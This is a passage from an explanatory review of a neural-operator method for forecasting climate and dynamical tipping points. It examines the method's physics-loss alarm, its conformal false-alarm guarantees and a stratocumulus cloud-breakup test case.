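Here û is the predicted path, dû/dt is its slope, and f is the right-hand side of the Lorenz equations. A computer has to estimate the slope from samples, so even a perfect forecast would usually score slightly above zero.

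The equations would give the faulty slope of 100 if ρ were 162. More generally, if a predicted path follows the Lorenz equations with a wrong value ρ′, the mismatch at each point is |X| × |ρ − ρ′|. The loss therefore rises if the network underestimates how far the forcing has drifted, even if the predicted motion is otherwise correct.

With the RNO, the alarm forecast the tipping point 64 seconds ahead with almost no timing error. The RNO's losses on pre-tipping data were lower and steadier than the MNO's, with fewer unusually high values. Even a small rise above the normal level therefore stands out, which makes a threshold easier to set.

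However, the test was easier than a real forecast would be. The alarm has to come at t = −23.5, when ρ is about 160.3. A forecaster with a single record of the system would have no data for ρ between 160.3 and 166. But the RNO was trained on ten other runs on the same schedule, and their pre-tipping portions apparently continued up to the tipping point. If so, its training data included that range and lacked only the chaotic behavior.

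The good timing could also have another explanation. If the training data stop at the tipping point, the system tips just as conditions move outside the training range, so an alarm that detected only the end of that range would give the same forecast. One could test this by ending the training data earlier, for example at ρ = 163, and checking whether the alarm stays at 166 or moves with the cut. The wing experiments come closest to this test, because in one of them the team trained networks on data from before an earlier transition and still forecast the later stall.

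### What if the equations are wrong?

Scientists rarely know every constant in a system's equations exactly. To imitate this uncertainty, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues added the same number, η, to all three Lorenz coefficients when they computed the physics loss, without changing the network or its predictions. The alarm's timing error remained below one second at a horizon of 64 seconds. Near the tipping point, ρ rises by about 0.12 per second, so this timing error corresponds to an error of less than about 0.12 in ρ.

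Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues used values of η from 1 to 20. The table shows that some of the resulting equations are badly wrong. Its last column gives the mismatch a *perfect* forecast would have at the example point above.

| η | First coefficient (true value 10) | ρ at the tipping point (true value 166) | Last coefficient (true value 2.67) | Mismatch of a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
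| 1 | 11 | 167 | 3.67 | 151 |
| 3 | 13 | 169 | 5.67 | 452 |
| 10 | 20 | 176 | 12.67 | 1,507 |
| 20 | 30 | 186 | 22.67 | 3,013 |

The true slope at that point has a magnitude of only 264, so with η = 20 the mismatch is more than eleven times as large as the slope. Almost all of the mismatch comes from the wrong equations. The alarm can still work because the team uses the same wrong equations to compute the normal range of the loss, which raises the threshold too. The team reports that the loss still shows a bump at the time of the forecast for η = 10 and η = 20.

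With errors this large, the loss depends mostly on the values of X, Y and Z rather than on how badly the forecast violates the physics. It also changes when the predicted motion changes character, so the alarm works as a general detector of unusual forecasts. That may be good enough in practice, and it makes the method more robust than its description suggests.

The test covers only one kind of mistake, though. Because η stays constant, the equations are wrong by the same amount in the calibration data and at the tipping point. A climate model might instead omit a process that grows stronger with warming. The resulting mismatch would grow over time and could cross the threshold even if no tipping point were near. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues don't report a Lorenz test with this kind of error.

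### The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky test

For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the physics loss has to check every point on the loop as well as every moment in time. It measures the amount by which the two sides of the equation differ when the prediction û is put in:

loss = ‖∂û/∂t + û ∂û/∂x + ∂²û/∂x² + κ(t) ∂⁴û/∂x⁴‖

The fourth derivative makes this a demanding check, because an error too small to see in a plot of the waves can dominate the loss. If the forecast contains a small spurious ripple that fits q times around the loop, the fourth-derivative term multiplies its size by q⁴. A ripple with q = 10 counts 10,000 times as much as an equally large ripple with q = 1, before the multiplication by κ.

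The team forecast this tipping point 16 seconds ahead. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of at most 7 per cent, the RNO's alarm was accurate but the MNO's was not. The RNO also came closer than the MNO to the true time at every other false-alarm rate the team tried. At horizons of one or two intervals, both networks gave accurate alarms.

The difference at 16 seconds comes mainly from how the networks behaved before the tipping point. The RNO's loss stayed low and steady there, while the MNO's fluctuated. This fits the MNO's much larger prediction errors at this range. If a network already predicts the waves poorly beforehand, its loss can't rise much at the tipping point.

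Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues describe their forecast horizons as several orders of magnitude longer than the time scales used in training. That overstates the horizon in the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky test, which is ten times one interval and only twice the five-step sequences used in training. The Lorenz horizon is 200 times the interval and about 17 times the training sequence.

It is also unclear whether the 16 seconds of warning were before t = 24, when κ reaches 0.08, or before about t = 40, when the waves turn chaotic. The later time is more likely. The RNO needs 8 seconds of warm-up, so its earliest 16-second forecast is for t = 24. If the team had counted that as the tipping point, it would have had almost no pre-tipping forecasts at this horizon from which to set an alarm threshold. If the tipping point was at about t = 40, the alarm came at about t = 24, well before the visible chaos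 but roughly when the forcing crossed the threshold of κ = 0.08. That could be too late for somebody hoping to stop the forcing.

The RNO's physics loss fell again soon after the tipping point. Because the alarm signal in this test is a temporary peak, it makes sense to act when the loss first crosses the threshold, without waiting for it to stay high. The drop also shows that a low loss doesn't mean the system is back in its old regime.

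### The law may contain the future

In both textbook tests, the physics loss includes the future forcing. Checking a Lorenz forecast for 64 seconds from now requires the value of ρ at that time, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky loss likewise requires the future value of κ. The team could get these values from the formulas it used to generate the data, but a real forecaster would have to know or assume them.

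The cloud test has the same requirement, because its law, the conservation of mass, involves carbon dioxide indirectly. In the cloud model, the air mass above the sea grows partly by drawing in air from above, at a rate that depends on how fast the cloud tops cool, which in turn depends on carbon dioxide. The airflow test avoids this requirement because its rule, that slow-moving air neither piles up nor thins out, is the same at every wing angle.

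An assumed path may be good enough if the forcing is predictable. In the cloud test, carbon dioxide grows by 10 per cent a year, with a small random variation. Over the 2.45-year horizon, this variation is typically about 4 parts per million, whereas the growth adds more than 100 parts per million even from the starting level of 400. Real emissions depend on policy and the economy, so any warning that a tipping point is likely by a certain date would have to be conditional on carbon dioxide following a certain path.

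The requirement also limits what the textbook tests can show. Someone who has the full Lorenz equations and the future values of ρ can solve the equations directly and see the chaos appear. The network may save time, but forecasting with it requires the same knowledge as solving the equations. The method is more useful where scientists know only part of the physics, or where a full simulation would take too long.

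### Drift can look like tipping

A rise in the loss may mean only that conditions have changed more than the network's forecast allows for. Suppose ρ stops rising at 160.3, just after the Lorenz forecast begins. The system would be safe, because chaos begins only at 166. But the RNO doesn't receive ρ as an input and has learned from runs in which ρ always kept rising. If the forecast continues that drift to 166 while the physics loss uses the true value of 160.3, the mismatch at a point where X = 10 is 10 × 5.7 = 57. This is more than the 40 in the earlier example and could cause a false alarm.

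The team ran one test with changing forcing and no tipping point. They tilted the wing up to 10 degrees and back, and at the strictest threshold the RNO and the MNO raised no alarm. However, they had also trained the networks on this kind of motion, including the reversal. The result shows that drift alone doesn't set off the alarm when the network has learned that drift, but not what happens when the forcing changes course in a new way.

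Older methods have a similar weakness. According to *Time Irreversibility as an Indicator of Approaching Tipping Points in Earth Subsystems* (2026), many current methods look for slowing recovery and are prone to false alarms, because changing noise can produce the same signal when no tipping point is approaching. The physics loss avoids this error because it doesn't depend on slowing recovery, but it can mistake ordinary change for an approaching tipping point for a different reason.

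### Wrong forecasts that obey the law

The opposite failure is a forecast that is badly wrong but breaks no physical law. For example, if û is zero everywhere and at all times, every term in the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation is zero, and so is the physics loss. X = Y = Z = 0 also satisfies the Lorenz equations, and a perfectly uniform wind passes the airflow check. If a network's predictions faded to one of these states after a tipping point, the loss would fall and the alarm would not go off. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky loss may have dropped because the predicted waves faded, but it would also have dropped if the predictions had become more realistic.

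Partial laws leave more room for such errors. The full Lorenz equations fix the slope of all three variables at every point, but conservation of mass is only one of the cloud model's five equations. A forecast could get the cloud cover wrong and still balance the air mass if the errors in the different terms cancelled.

A network could also fail to warn of a tipping point because it predicts too well. If it learned the system's true rules and the drift in the forcing, its predictions would remain correct in the new regime, and the loss would stay low. This is a realistic possibility. Quanta Magazine (2022) described a series of papers in which machine-learning algorithms predicted tipping points in standard test systems and some features of the behaviour afterwards. Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Scientists Crack Open AI’s ‘Black Box’* (2026) reported evidence from researchers in India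 that networks can learn the laws behind chaotic systems and do more than memorize past patterns.

A fairly simple solution to this problem is to look at the forecast as well as its physics loss. A network that correctly continues past the Lorenz tipping point will predict chaos, and the change from a regular cycle is easy to see. A more dangerous case is a network that is good enough to obey the physical law but not good enough to predict the change.

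Some researchers are making networks more physically consistent. *New approach enables physically consistent AI models of chaotic systems* (Chandler, 2026) describes an MIT method that guarantees a network's predictions can't grow without limit. Such a network could still break other laws, so the alarm could still work, but the network's failures might be less dramatic. If designers built the alarm's law into a network, for example by allowing it to produce only airflow that neither piles up nor thins out, the physics loss would always be close to zero, and the alarm would need a different law.

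### Does it work for every kind of tipping point?

The simple equations used earlier to explain the three causes of tipping can also be used to examine the team's claim to cover arbitrary tipping points. Suppose a network always predicts that the old behaviour will continue. How large must the physics loss be once that behaviour is no longer possible?

| Cause of tipping | Equation | Forecast of the old behaviour | Smallest possible mismatch |
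|---|---|---|---|
| Bifurcation | dx/dt = r − x², with r below 0 | x stays at rest | −r |
| Rate of change | dx/dt = r − (x − λ)², with λ rising at a speed v greater than r | x keeps pace with λ | v − r |
| Noise | dx/dt = x − x³, plus random shocks | x stays at rest at 1 | 0 |

After a bifurcation, the equation has no resting state, so any forecast that x stays at rest violates it. If r = −0.05, for example, x must fall at a rate of at least 0.05, but the forecast has a slope of zero. Similarly, in rate-induced tipping, once λ moves too fast, no path that keeps pace with it can satisfy the equation. The alarm could therefore detect both kinds of tipping in principle, even though rate-induced tipping involves no loss of stability.

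In both cases, however, the mismatch starts at zero and grows only gradually. Suppose r falls by 0.01 per unit of time, the forecast stays at x = 0 and the alarm threshold is 0.05. The estimated tipping time is then five units too late. The RNO's small timing errors on the Lorenz system suggest that its forecasts fail more abruptly. But in the team's fastest wing test, the estimated stall times from all three networks tended to be too late at the thresholds tested.

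The method appears to miss noise-induced tipping. In the last row of the table, the resting state at x = 1 exists both before and after the random shock that pushes the system out of it. A forecast that x will stay there satisfies the equation exactly, so the loss doesn't trigger the alarm. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from how they define the alarm. A longer horizon or a more accurate network wouldn't help, because the forecast already satisfies the equation and misses only a random event.

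## How far can its false-alarm rate be trusted?

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues give every alarm threshold a false-alarm rate, α, which is the highest probability of an alarm on pre-tipping data that they will tolerate. They set the threshold with a form of conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to estimate how large its next error is likely to be. Their proof holds if the errors are independent and come from a distribution that doesn't change, but the errors in their tests are unlikely to meet either condition. Even a valid rate would apply only to a single forecast, and a warning system makes many.

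### Conformal prediction

Suppose a forecaster has predicted the temperature on 99 days, and the 90th smallest error was 3 degrees. If tomorrow's error is of the same kind as those 99, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. The forecaster can therefore predict tomorrow's temperature to within 3 degrees with a 90 per cent chance of being right, whatever forecasting method they use.

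With n past errors, the limit is the error ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Errors are "of the same kind" here if they are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Errors are not exchangeable if they come in runs, as when a forecaster keeps underestimating a heatwave, or if they grow from year to year.

### The team's threshold

In the tipping-point alarm, the physics loss plays the part of the error. The team sets the threshold in four steps:

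1. Run the network on the calibration set at the chosen horizon and collect n physics losses.
2. For every value p, compute F̂(p), the fraction of these losses that are no larger than p. This gives a curve that climbs from 0 to 1.
3. Lower the whole curve by a margin ε.
4. Set the threshold, l(α), at the smallest loss where the lowered curve reaches 1 − α.

The margin is

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

It allows for an unlucky calibration set. Let F be the true curve, the one that unlimited pre-tipping data would give. If the losses are independent draws from F, then with probability at least 1 − δ, F̂ stays within ε of F everywhere. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved an inequality of this form in 1956, and Massart found its best constant in 1990.

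With 1,000 losses and δ = 0.001, for example, ε is 0.062. For α = 0.10, the lowered curve must reach 0.90, so F̂ must reach 0.962, and the threshold is the 962nd smallest loss. Under the standard conformal rule, it would be the 901st.

The team's proposition is that an alarm at l(α) has a false-alarm rate of at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof is short:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, F is never more than ε below F̂.
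2. At the threshold, F̂ − ε is at least 1 − α, so F is at least 1 − α too.
3. A false alarm is a pre-tipping loss above the threshold. Its probability is 1 − F, which is at most α.

The lowered curve never rises above 1 − ε, so no α smaller than ε gives a usable threshold. At α = ε, the threshold is the largest loss in the calibration set. With δ = 0.001, an α of 0.03 requires about 4,200 calibration samples, compared with 33 under the standard rule, and an α of 0.07 requires about 780, compared with 14.

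The extra data allows the team to give a stronger guarantee. The standard guarantee limits only the average false-alarm rate across all the calibration sets a forecaster might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a rate well above α. The team's bound applies to the threshold in use, with 99.9 per cent confidence. It also holds for every α at once, so a user can compare several thresholds before choosing one.

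The bound is very conservative at its smallest α. If the losses are exchangeable, the probability that a new loss exceeds the largest of 4,200 is 1 in 4,201, or 0.024 per cent, but the guaranteed upper limit is 3 per cent.

### Counting the samples

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues describe their calibration sets by the number of simulated runs. The table compares this number with the number of samples the formula requires. The team used δ = 0.001 for the Lorenz test, and the same value is assumed in the table for the other two tests.

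| Test | Runs held back for calibration | Smallest α if each run is one sample | α used | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 5, shared with testing | 0.87 | 0.03 | 4,200 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 30 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 780 |
| Clouds | 100 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 780 |

Every case has far too few runs, so the samples must be time windows, many cut from each run. A Lorenz run contains about 1,800 separate 0.32-second windows that the network can forecast 64 seconds ahead and that end before the tipping point. Two or three runs would therefore give an ε that rounds to 0.03. In the cloud test, eight windows from each run would be enough.

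The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky numbers are harder to explain. Even if the tipping point is at t = 40, the warm-up and the 16-second horizon leave only about 11 non-overlapping windows per run, or 330 in all. The smallest possible α would then be about 0.11. To reach an α of 0.07, the team must have used overlapping windows, included forecasts at shorter horizons, or accepted a δ of about 0.08.

It would also help to know how the team divided the five Lorenz runs between calibration and testing. If any run was used for both, it could not produce a false alarm at the smallest α, because the threshold would be at least as high as every pre-tipping loss in that run.

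### Windows from the same run are related

Neighbouring windows in a Lorenz run have almost the same forcing, and the network forecasts them from almost the same data. If it does badly on one, it will probably do badly on the next, so 4,200 windows contain less information than 4,200 independent samples.

Suppose each window is marked 1 if its loss exceeds the threshold and 0 if not, and the marks have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, 0.81 between windows two steps apart, and so on. The average mark over n windows is then about as uncertain as the average over n/19 independent ones. The 4,200 windows therefore count as roughly 220, which raises ε in the formula from 0.03 to 0.13.

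Recent theory is more reassuring about the standard conformal rule. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, simulated errors that shared some random shocks with their neighbours. Intervals meant to cover 90 per cent of new values covered slightly fewer, and the shortfall was roughly proportional to t/n, where t is the number of steps over which the dependence lasts and n is the number of samples. They then proved a bound proportional to t/n for stationary series whose dependence on the past fades. Ignoring constants, if the dependence lasts 10 steps and there are 1,000 samples, this bound allows a shortfall of about 1 percentage point, whereas an earlier bound, proportional to √(t/n), allowed 10. Their result also covers models that use a fixed number of past observations, which fits an RNO that starts each forecast from a five-stretch warm-up.

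However, this is a result about the average over possible calibration sets, and the team promises a rate for one particular threshold. Dependence does more damage there. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, studied how far the rate that a user actually sees can stray from the nominal one. For a stationary series with short memory, n calibration windows and m new ones, the typical deviation is

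σ√(1/n + 1/m)

Positive correlation between windows increases σ. If the dependence fades very slowly, the deviation also shrinks more slowly as data accumulate. In one case covered by Zhai and colleagues' theory, halving the deviation takes 32 times as much data, compared with four times for independent errors. They also give a way to estimate σ from blocks of consecutive windows, which the Caltech-led team could use to check whether the false alarms in its own tests are consistent with α.

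### The system is changing

Non-stationarity is a more serious problem than dependence between observations. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) concludes that the standard conformal method is only mildly inaccurate for stationary series with weak dependence, but that "the true problem is non-stationarity", against which the theory gives limited protection. This limitation applies to forecasting tipping points because the method has to work on non-stationary systems.

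In the Lorenz example, the false-alarm rate could be low over the whole run but high near the tipping point. Of the run's 1,800 windows, about 57 per cent come from the period when ρ is below 155, far from its tipping value of 166. Only 5 per cent come from the final 29 seconds, when ρ is above 163. A false-alarm rate of 3 per cent over the whole run could therefore mean no false alarms in the first 95 per cent of windows and a rate of 60 per cent in the rest. This would matter little here, since an alarm in those last windows would put the tipping point less than half a minute too early. But α doesn't give the chance of a false alarm under present conditions, which is what a forecaster wants to know.

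Because all the Lorenz runs share one schedule, the calibration and test runs contain the same mixture of easy and hard windows. A forecaster with a single record would have to calibrate on past conditions and apply the threshold to new ones. If the network's losses grow as conditions drift, the false-alarm rate can rise far above α even when no tipping point is near.

One remedy is to keep recalibrating on recent data. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) derives how much past data this approach should use. For a steady drift, the best number of recent observations grows as the two-thirds power of the total. With 4,200 windows, that means keeping about the last 260, ignoring constants. With so few samples, the smallest α in the team's formula would rise to 0.12.

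Recalibration would also be awkward for this alarm. The forecaster can compute the physics loss for a future window immediately, but can't be sure that the window is pre-tipping until its time arrives. The newest usable losses are therefore one forecast horizon old, which is 64 seconds in the Lorenz test. If the loss rises gradually on the way to a tipping point, a threshold that follows recent losses will also rise and may hide the signal.

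### A rate for each window

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues write that their proposition holds simultaneously for all values of α and all time steps. This is correct for α, but it is true for time steps only in the sense that each window, taken separately, has a false-alarm probability of at most α. The proposition does not limit the probability of at least one false alarm over a long run.

If α is 0.07 and the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in fifty windows can be as high as

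1 − 0.93⁵⁰ = 0.97

With α = 0.03, the chance of at least one false alarm in fifty independent windows can still be 78 per cent. Correlation between windows makes false alarms cluster, so fewer runs contain one, but the expected number stays the same, at up to 3.5 in fifty windows when α is 0.07. A forecaster could divide the 7 per cent among the fifty windows, allowing each a false-alarm rate of 0.14 per cent, but by the team's formula that would take about 1.9 million calibration samples.

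The team acknowledges that on a long enough run, the method will struggle to avoid an alarm at any α above the smallest one available. Its test without a tipping point, in which the wing tilts to 10 degrees and back, supports this. The physics loss varied much less than in runs with a tipping point, but the RNO and the MNO avoided a false alarm only at the smallest of the three values of α, and the RNN raised one at all three.

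The wing turns at 0.33 degrees per time unit (the time the air takes to travel the width of the wing), so the whole motion lasts about 60 time units, or 600 forecasting intervals of 0.1. Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per interval would produce about six false alarms. The RNO and the MNO could avoid false alarms because, at the smallest α, the alarm goes off only when a loss exceeds every loss in the calibration set, which should be much rarer than α suggests. One motion at one speed is also weak evidence for a low rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 7 per cent of such runs would set off an alarm, the team would need about 42 independent runs with no alarms.

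When many runs are available, treating each run as one sample gives a false-alarm rate for a whole run. The standard conformal rule is applied to the highest physics loss that each calibration run reaches before the tipping point. With the 100 cloud runs and α = 0.07, the threshold would be the 94th smallest of these maxima. A new run would then have at most a 7 per cent chance of any false alarm, provided it followed the same kind of forcing as the calibration runs. This would hold however strongly its windows depended on each other and however much the system drifted during the run. The 30 Kuramoto–Sivashinsky runs could support a rate as low as about 3 per cent, but the five Lorenz runs could not support one below 17 per cent, and the real climate has only one run.

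### Missed tipping points and the choice of α

The proposition covers only false alarms. An alarm that never goes off has a false-alarm rate of zero, so it satisfies the guarantee for every α and misses every tipping point. The calibration set contains only pre-tipping losses, which can't be used to estimate how high or how quickly the loss will rise afterwards. The method therefore has no bound on the probability of missing a tipping point or on the error in its timing.

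A smaller α reduces false alarms by raising the threshold, so the alarm comes later or not at all. In the fastest wing test, the stall forecasts tended to come too late. Larger values of α gave accurate timing, but the team reported results for the three smallest for consistency with its other tests. A larger calibration set has a similar drawback. As the team points out, it makes the strictest threshold better at suppressing false alarms. It does so only because the largest loss in a bigger set is usually higher, which means a real tipping point must also produce a larger violation to be detected.

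Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues advise users to weigh early detection against false alarms for their application and to consider the quality of the network. If users have representative runs with known tipping points, they suggest testing different values of α on them and fixing one before deployment. The bound still holds after this tuning because it covers every α at once, but the tuning requires examples of the event that the method was designed to forecast without examples. Climate scientists could take the examples from simulations, but the chosen α would then suit the simulated tipping point, and the real one might raise the physics loss more slowly or by less.

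## How well did it forecast the loss of low clouds?

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues forecast the loss of low clouds 2.45 years ahead with an error of 0.03 years, or about 11 days, using conservation of mass as the only physical law. The task was easier than it sounds, though, because carbon dioxide followed almost the same path in every run and the network had to predict only seven steps.

### How more carbon dioxide could break up the clouds

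Stratocumulus clouds form low, almost unbroken layers a few hundred metres thick over cool subtropical seas, such as those off California, Peru and Namibia. They cover about a fifth of the tropical oceans. According to Physics World's *Carbon rise could cause cloud tipping point*, they reflect 30 to 60 per cent of the sunlight that reaches them.

Clouds also trap heat, because they absorb infrared radiation from below and emit less to space. This effect is strong for high clouds, whose tops are very cold, but weak for stratocumulus, whose tops are nearly as warm as the sea. Stratocumulus clouds cool the Earth by about 8 °C overall, according to an estimate in *The role of small-scale cloud, aerosol, and radiation processes for Earth's climate* (Singer, 2024).

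Convection in a stratocumulus deck starts at the top, unlike most convection, which starts when a warm surface heats the air above it. The cloud top loses heat by emitting infrared radiation, so the air there becomes denser and sinks. Moist air rises from the sea to replace it, supplying the cloud with water.

Carbon dioxide above the cloud absorbs infrared radiation and emits some of it back down, so the cloud top cools more slowly. If the cooling becomes too weak, the sinking air no longer reaches the sea surface, and the cloud loses its moisture supply. Atmospheric scientists call this decoupling. Singer uses a ratio from earlier research to measure how close a cloud deck is to it:

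D = (L / R) × (h / z)

L is the heat that evaporation carries up from the sea, R is the cooling at the cloud top, h is the thickness of the cloud, and z is the height of the cloud top above the sea. The cloud is cut off when D exceeds 1. If evaporation carries 100 watts per square metre, the cloud top loses 80, and h is 40 per cent of z, then D is 0.5. If the cooling halves and nothing else changes, D reaches 1.

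Once a deck starts to thin, three feedbacks speed up the loss:

1. Less cloud means less cooling at the cloud top, which weakens the circulation further.
2. More sunlight reaches the sea, which warms and evaporates faster, so L rises.
3. The warmer air above the cloud holds more water vapour. This is also a greenhouse gas, so R falls again.

Global climate models cannot simulate this process directly because their grid cells are typically about 100 kilometres wide, while the turbulence that matters in these clouds occurs at scales of about 10 metres. In *Possible climate transitions from breakup of stratocumulus decks under greenhouse warming*, Schneider, Kaul and Pressel (2019) therefore used large-eddy simulation, which calculates the larger turbulent motions and approximates the smallest. They simulated one patch of subtropical ocean and represented the rest of the tropics in a simplified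 way.

In the simulations, the clouds broke up when carbon dioxide rose above about 1,200 parts per million (ppm), roughly three times the 2019 level. The Earth then warmed by about 8 °C, according to Caltech's *High CO2 Levels Can Destabilize Marine Layer Clouds*. The simulations also showed hysteresis, meaning that between about 300 and 1,200 ppm the patch could be either cloudy or mostly clear, depending on its past.

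Later simulations by the same group produced a higher threshold and less warming. *Simulations show radiation changes cause sea-covering clouds to break up* (2020) describes these experiments, which isolated the effect of carbon dioxide on infrared radiation. The clouds broke up at 1,700 ppm, and the tropical sea surface warmed by about 5 °C in an extreme scenario.

### A cloud model with five equations

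Large-eddy simulations take too much computing power to produce hundreds of long runs. Singer and Schneider reduced the problem to five variables for a single patch of ocean and the air above it, up to the cloud top. Carbon dioxide is the only outside influence.

| Variable | What the equation represents | What changes the variable |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the air layer | Conservation of mass | Air drawn in from above, sinking air, extra mixing by cumulus clouds |
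| Energy of the air | Conservation of energy | Heat from the sea, warm air from above, cooling at the cloud top, export to other regions |
| Water in the air | Conservation of water | Evaporation, dry air from above, export to other regions |
| Cloud fraction | Gradual adjustment to a level that depends on D | Anything that changes D |
| Sea surface temperature | Energy balance of the top metre of ocean | Sunlight, infrared radiation, evaporation, direct heating of the air, heat uptake by the ocean |

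The fourth equation is an empirical rule rather than a conservation law. Over about two days, it moves the cloud fraction towards a value that falls steeply as D rises. With Singer's settings, this value is 96 per cent when D is 0.35, 64 per cent when D is 0.7 and 28 per cent when D is 1. The curve has no jump, so the abrupt collapse comes from the feedbacks. A small loss of cloud raises D, which removes more cloud.

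Singer first increased carbon dioxide in steps, letting the model settle each time. The cloud deck persisted at 1,200 ppm and broke up at 1,300 ppm. Singer then lowered the concentration from 1,800 ppm, and the clouds returned only when it reached 400 ppm.

The model is simple enough to show which feedbacks matter. When Singer fixed both the sea temperature and the temperature difference between the cloud layer and the air above, the clouds survived even at 8,000 ppm of carbon dioxide. When Singer instead stopped extra water vapour from affecting the infrared radiation, the threshold for cloud loss rose to 2,800 ppm. In this model, the direct effect of carbon dioxide on the cloud top starts the process, but the clouds break up only if the sea also warms.

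Salazar and Tziperman (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Exploring Subtropical Stratocumulus Multiple Equilibria Using a Mixed-Layer Model*, using a similar model that they developed independently. In their model, clouds broke up without either the water-vapour feedback or the feedback between cloud cover and sea temperature. They attribute the two possible states mainly to how a cloud's ability to emit infrared radiation depends on how much liquid water it holds. The two experiments may not be equivalent, because Singer kept the sea from warming, whatever the cause. Still, researchers do not yet agree on which feedbacks are essential.

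### Could it happen on Earth?

The basic mechanism is well understood, but the threshold is very uncertain. In Singer's model, the threshold drops from 1,900 to 750 ppm if heat and moisture pass from the sea to the air 7 per cent more easily. Salazar and Tziperman found that the range of concentrations at which two states are possible depends strongly on rain and on how fast the cloud draws in dry air from above. Both processes depend on the behaviour of tiny droplets, which is hard to simulate.

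The agreement between these models on hysteresis is also weaker evidence than it seems. Singer adjusted three constants to match the 2019 simulations, giving the highest and lowest carbon dioxide concentrations about 20 times as much weight as the others so that the model would keep its hysteresis. Salazar and Tziperman tuned several of their constants to the same simulations. An earlier large-eddy study by Bellon and Geoffroy, which Salazar and Tziperman describe, provides some separate support. It found both cloudy and clear states at sea temperatures between 288 and 294 kelvin (15 to 21 °C), but it varied the sea temperature directly instead of carbon dioxide.

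A real cloud deck may also shrink gradually. Singer calculated the carbon dioxide threshold for different present-day sea temperatures and found that it ranged from 2,350 ppm for the coldest water (288 kelvin) down to today's level for the warmest (294 kelvin). As carbon dioxide rises, the edge of the deck would therefore retreat towards the cold water near the coast. Each patch might tip abruptly, but average cloud cover over the whole region would change smoothly, so a record of that average might contain no single tipping point to forecast. Other scientists also questioned in 2019 whether all the clouds would break up at one threshold, as Scientific American's *Clouds May Hold the Key to Future Warming* reported.

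To include the effects of global winds and weather, Singer put the rule linking cloud cover to D into a global climate model. When Singer abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level, low cloud cover fell by 15 to 20 per cent at six sites in the south-east Pacific, and the cloud decks retreated towards the continents. The simulated Earth warmed by about 11 °C, slightly less than the 12 °C in the standard version of the model. This preliminary run showed no sudden global collapse, but it couldn't rule one out, because four times the pre-industrial level is only 1,140 ppm, below the threshold in Singer's simpler model. Singer had not yet tested higher concentrations or whether the clouds would return if carbon dioxide fell.

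Evidence from the distant past is indirect. Climate models have trouble reproducing the extreme warmth of the early Eocene, about 50 million years ago, when carbon dioxide was around 2,000 ppm. Kate Marvel, a NASA climate scientist who was not involved in the 2019 study, said in Carbon Brief's *Extreme CO2 levels could trigger clouds tipping point* that a loss of stratocumulus could explain why the models are too cool. But other processes missing from the models could also be responsible.

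A break-up this century seems unlikely. Scientific American put carbon dioxide at about 1,000 ppm in 2100 if governments do nothing to limit emissions, and Singer considers the concentrations needed for a break-up irrelevant to climate change this century. In ScienceAlert's *High levels of CO2 could stop these cooling clouds from forming* (2019), the MIT atmospheric scientist Kerry Emanuel called the idea of a break-up "plausible, but not yet proven". His assessment still seems right. Quanta Magazine's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* (2026) explains that clouds remain a major reason scientists can't say exactly how hot the planet will get.

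### The forecast

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues generated 150 runs of the five-equation model, each 20 years long. They used 45 for training, 100 for calibration and 5 for testing. In every run, carbon dioxide follows the same formula:

CO₂(t) = 400 × 1.1ᵗ + 2.5 W(t)

t is time in years, and W(t) is a random walk that differs from run to run. The concentration grows from 400 ppm to about 2,700 ppm in 20 years, passing 1,300 ppm after about 12.4 years. It never falls, so the test covers the loss of the clouds but not their recovery.

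The network's input is the five variables in the table, without the forcing, as in the textbook tests. The warm-up takes five intervals of about 128 days, and the team found that the exact interval length made little difference.

With the false-alarm rate set at α = 0.07, the alarm on the test run that the team presents was 0.03 years from the true tipping point. Carbon dioxide grows by only 0.3 per cent in that time, or about 4 ppm near the threshold. The team repeated the forecast with all five equations in the physics loss and α = 0.08, and again reported an error of 0.03 years.

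For the full set of equations, the team divided each part of the physics loss by the current size of the corresponding variable to put the five variables on a comparable scale. The energy of the air is around 300,000 joules per kilogram, while its water content is around 0.01 kilograms per kilogram. Without rescaling, a tiny relative error in the energy would outweigh a large one in the water.

Mass conservation worked as well as the full equations, probably because it already contains much of the relevant physics. In simplified notation, the equation is:

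dz/dt = e − sz + v

Here z is the depth of the layer, e is the rate at which the layer draws in air from above, s sets how fast air sinks, and v is extra mixing by cumulus clouds. Cloud cover affects v directly and e through cooling at the cloud top. A forecast with the wrong cloud cover will therefore usually violate this equation, even though cloud cover has its own equation.

The check is also sensitive to small errors, because it compares large flows that nearly cancel. At the sinking rate that Salazar and Tziperman take from the 2019 simulations, a layer 1,000 metres deep loses about 520 metres of depth a day to sinking air and gains about as much from above. If a forecast implied an inflow 5 per cent too small, the layer would have to shrink by 26 metres a day, so a forecast that also showed a steady depth would be clearly inconsistent.

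However, this check requires more than mass conservation. A forecaster also needs formulas for e and v, which Singer and Schneider based on theory, observations and high-resolution simulations. In the test, those formulas were exactly right because they had also generated the data. For real clouds, the rate at which air enters from above is one of the main uncertainties. The test therefore shows that one equation can be enough when it is correct, but it doesn't show how the alarm would perform if the formulas for e and v were wrong.

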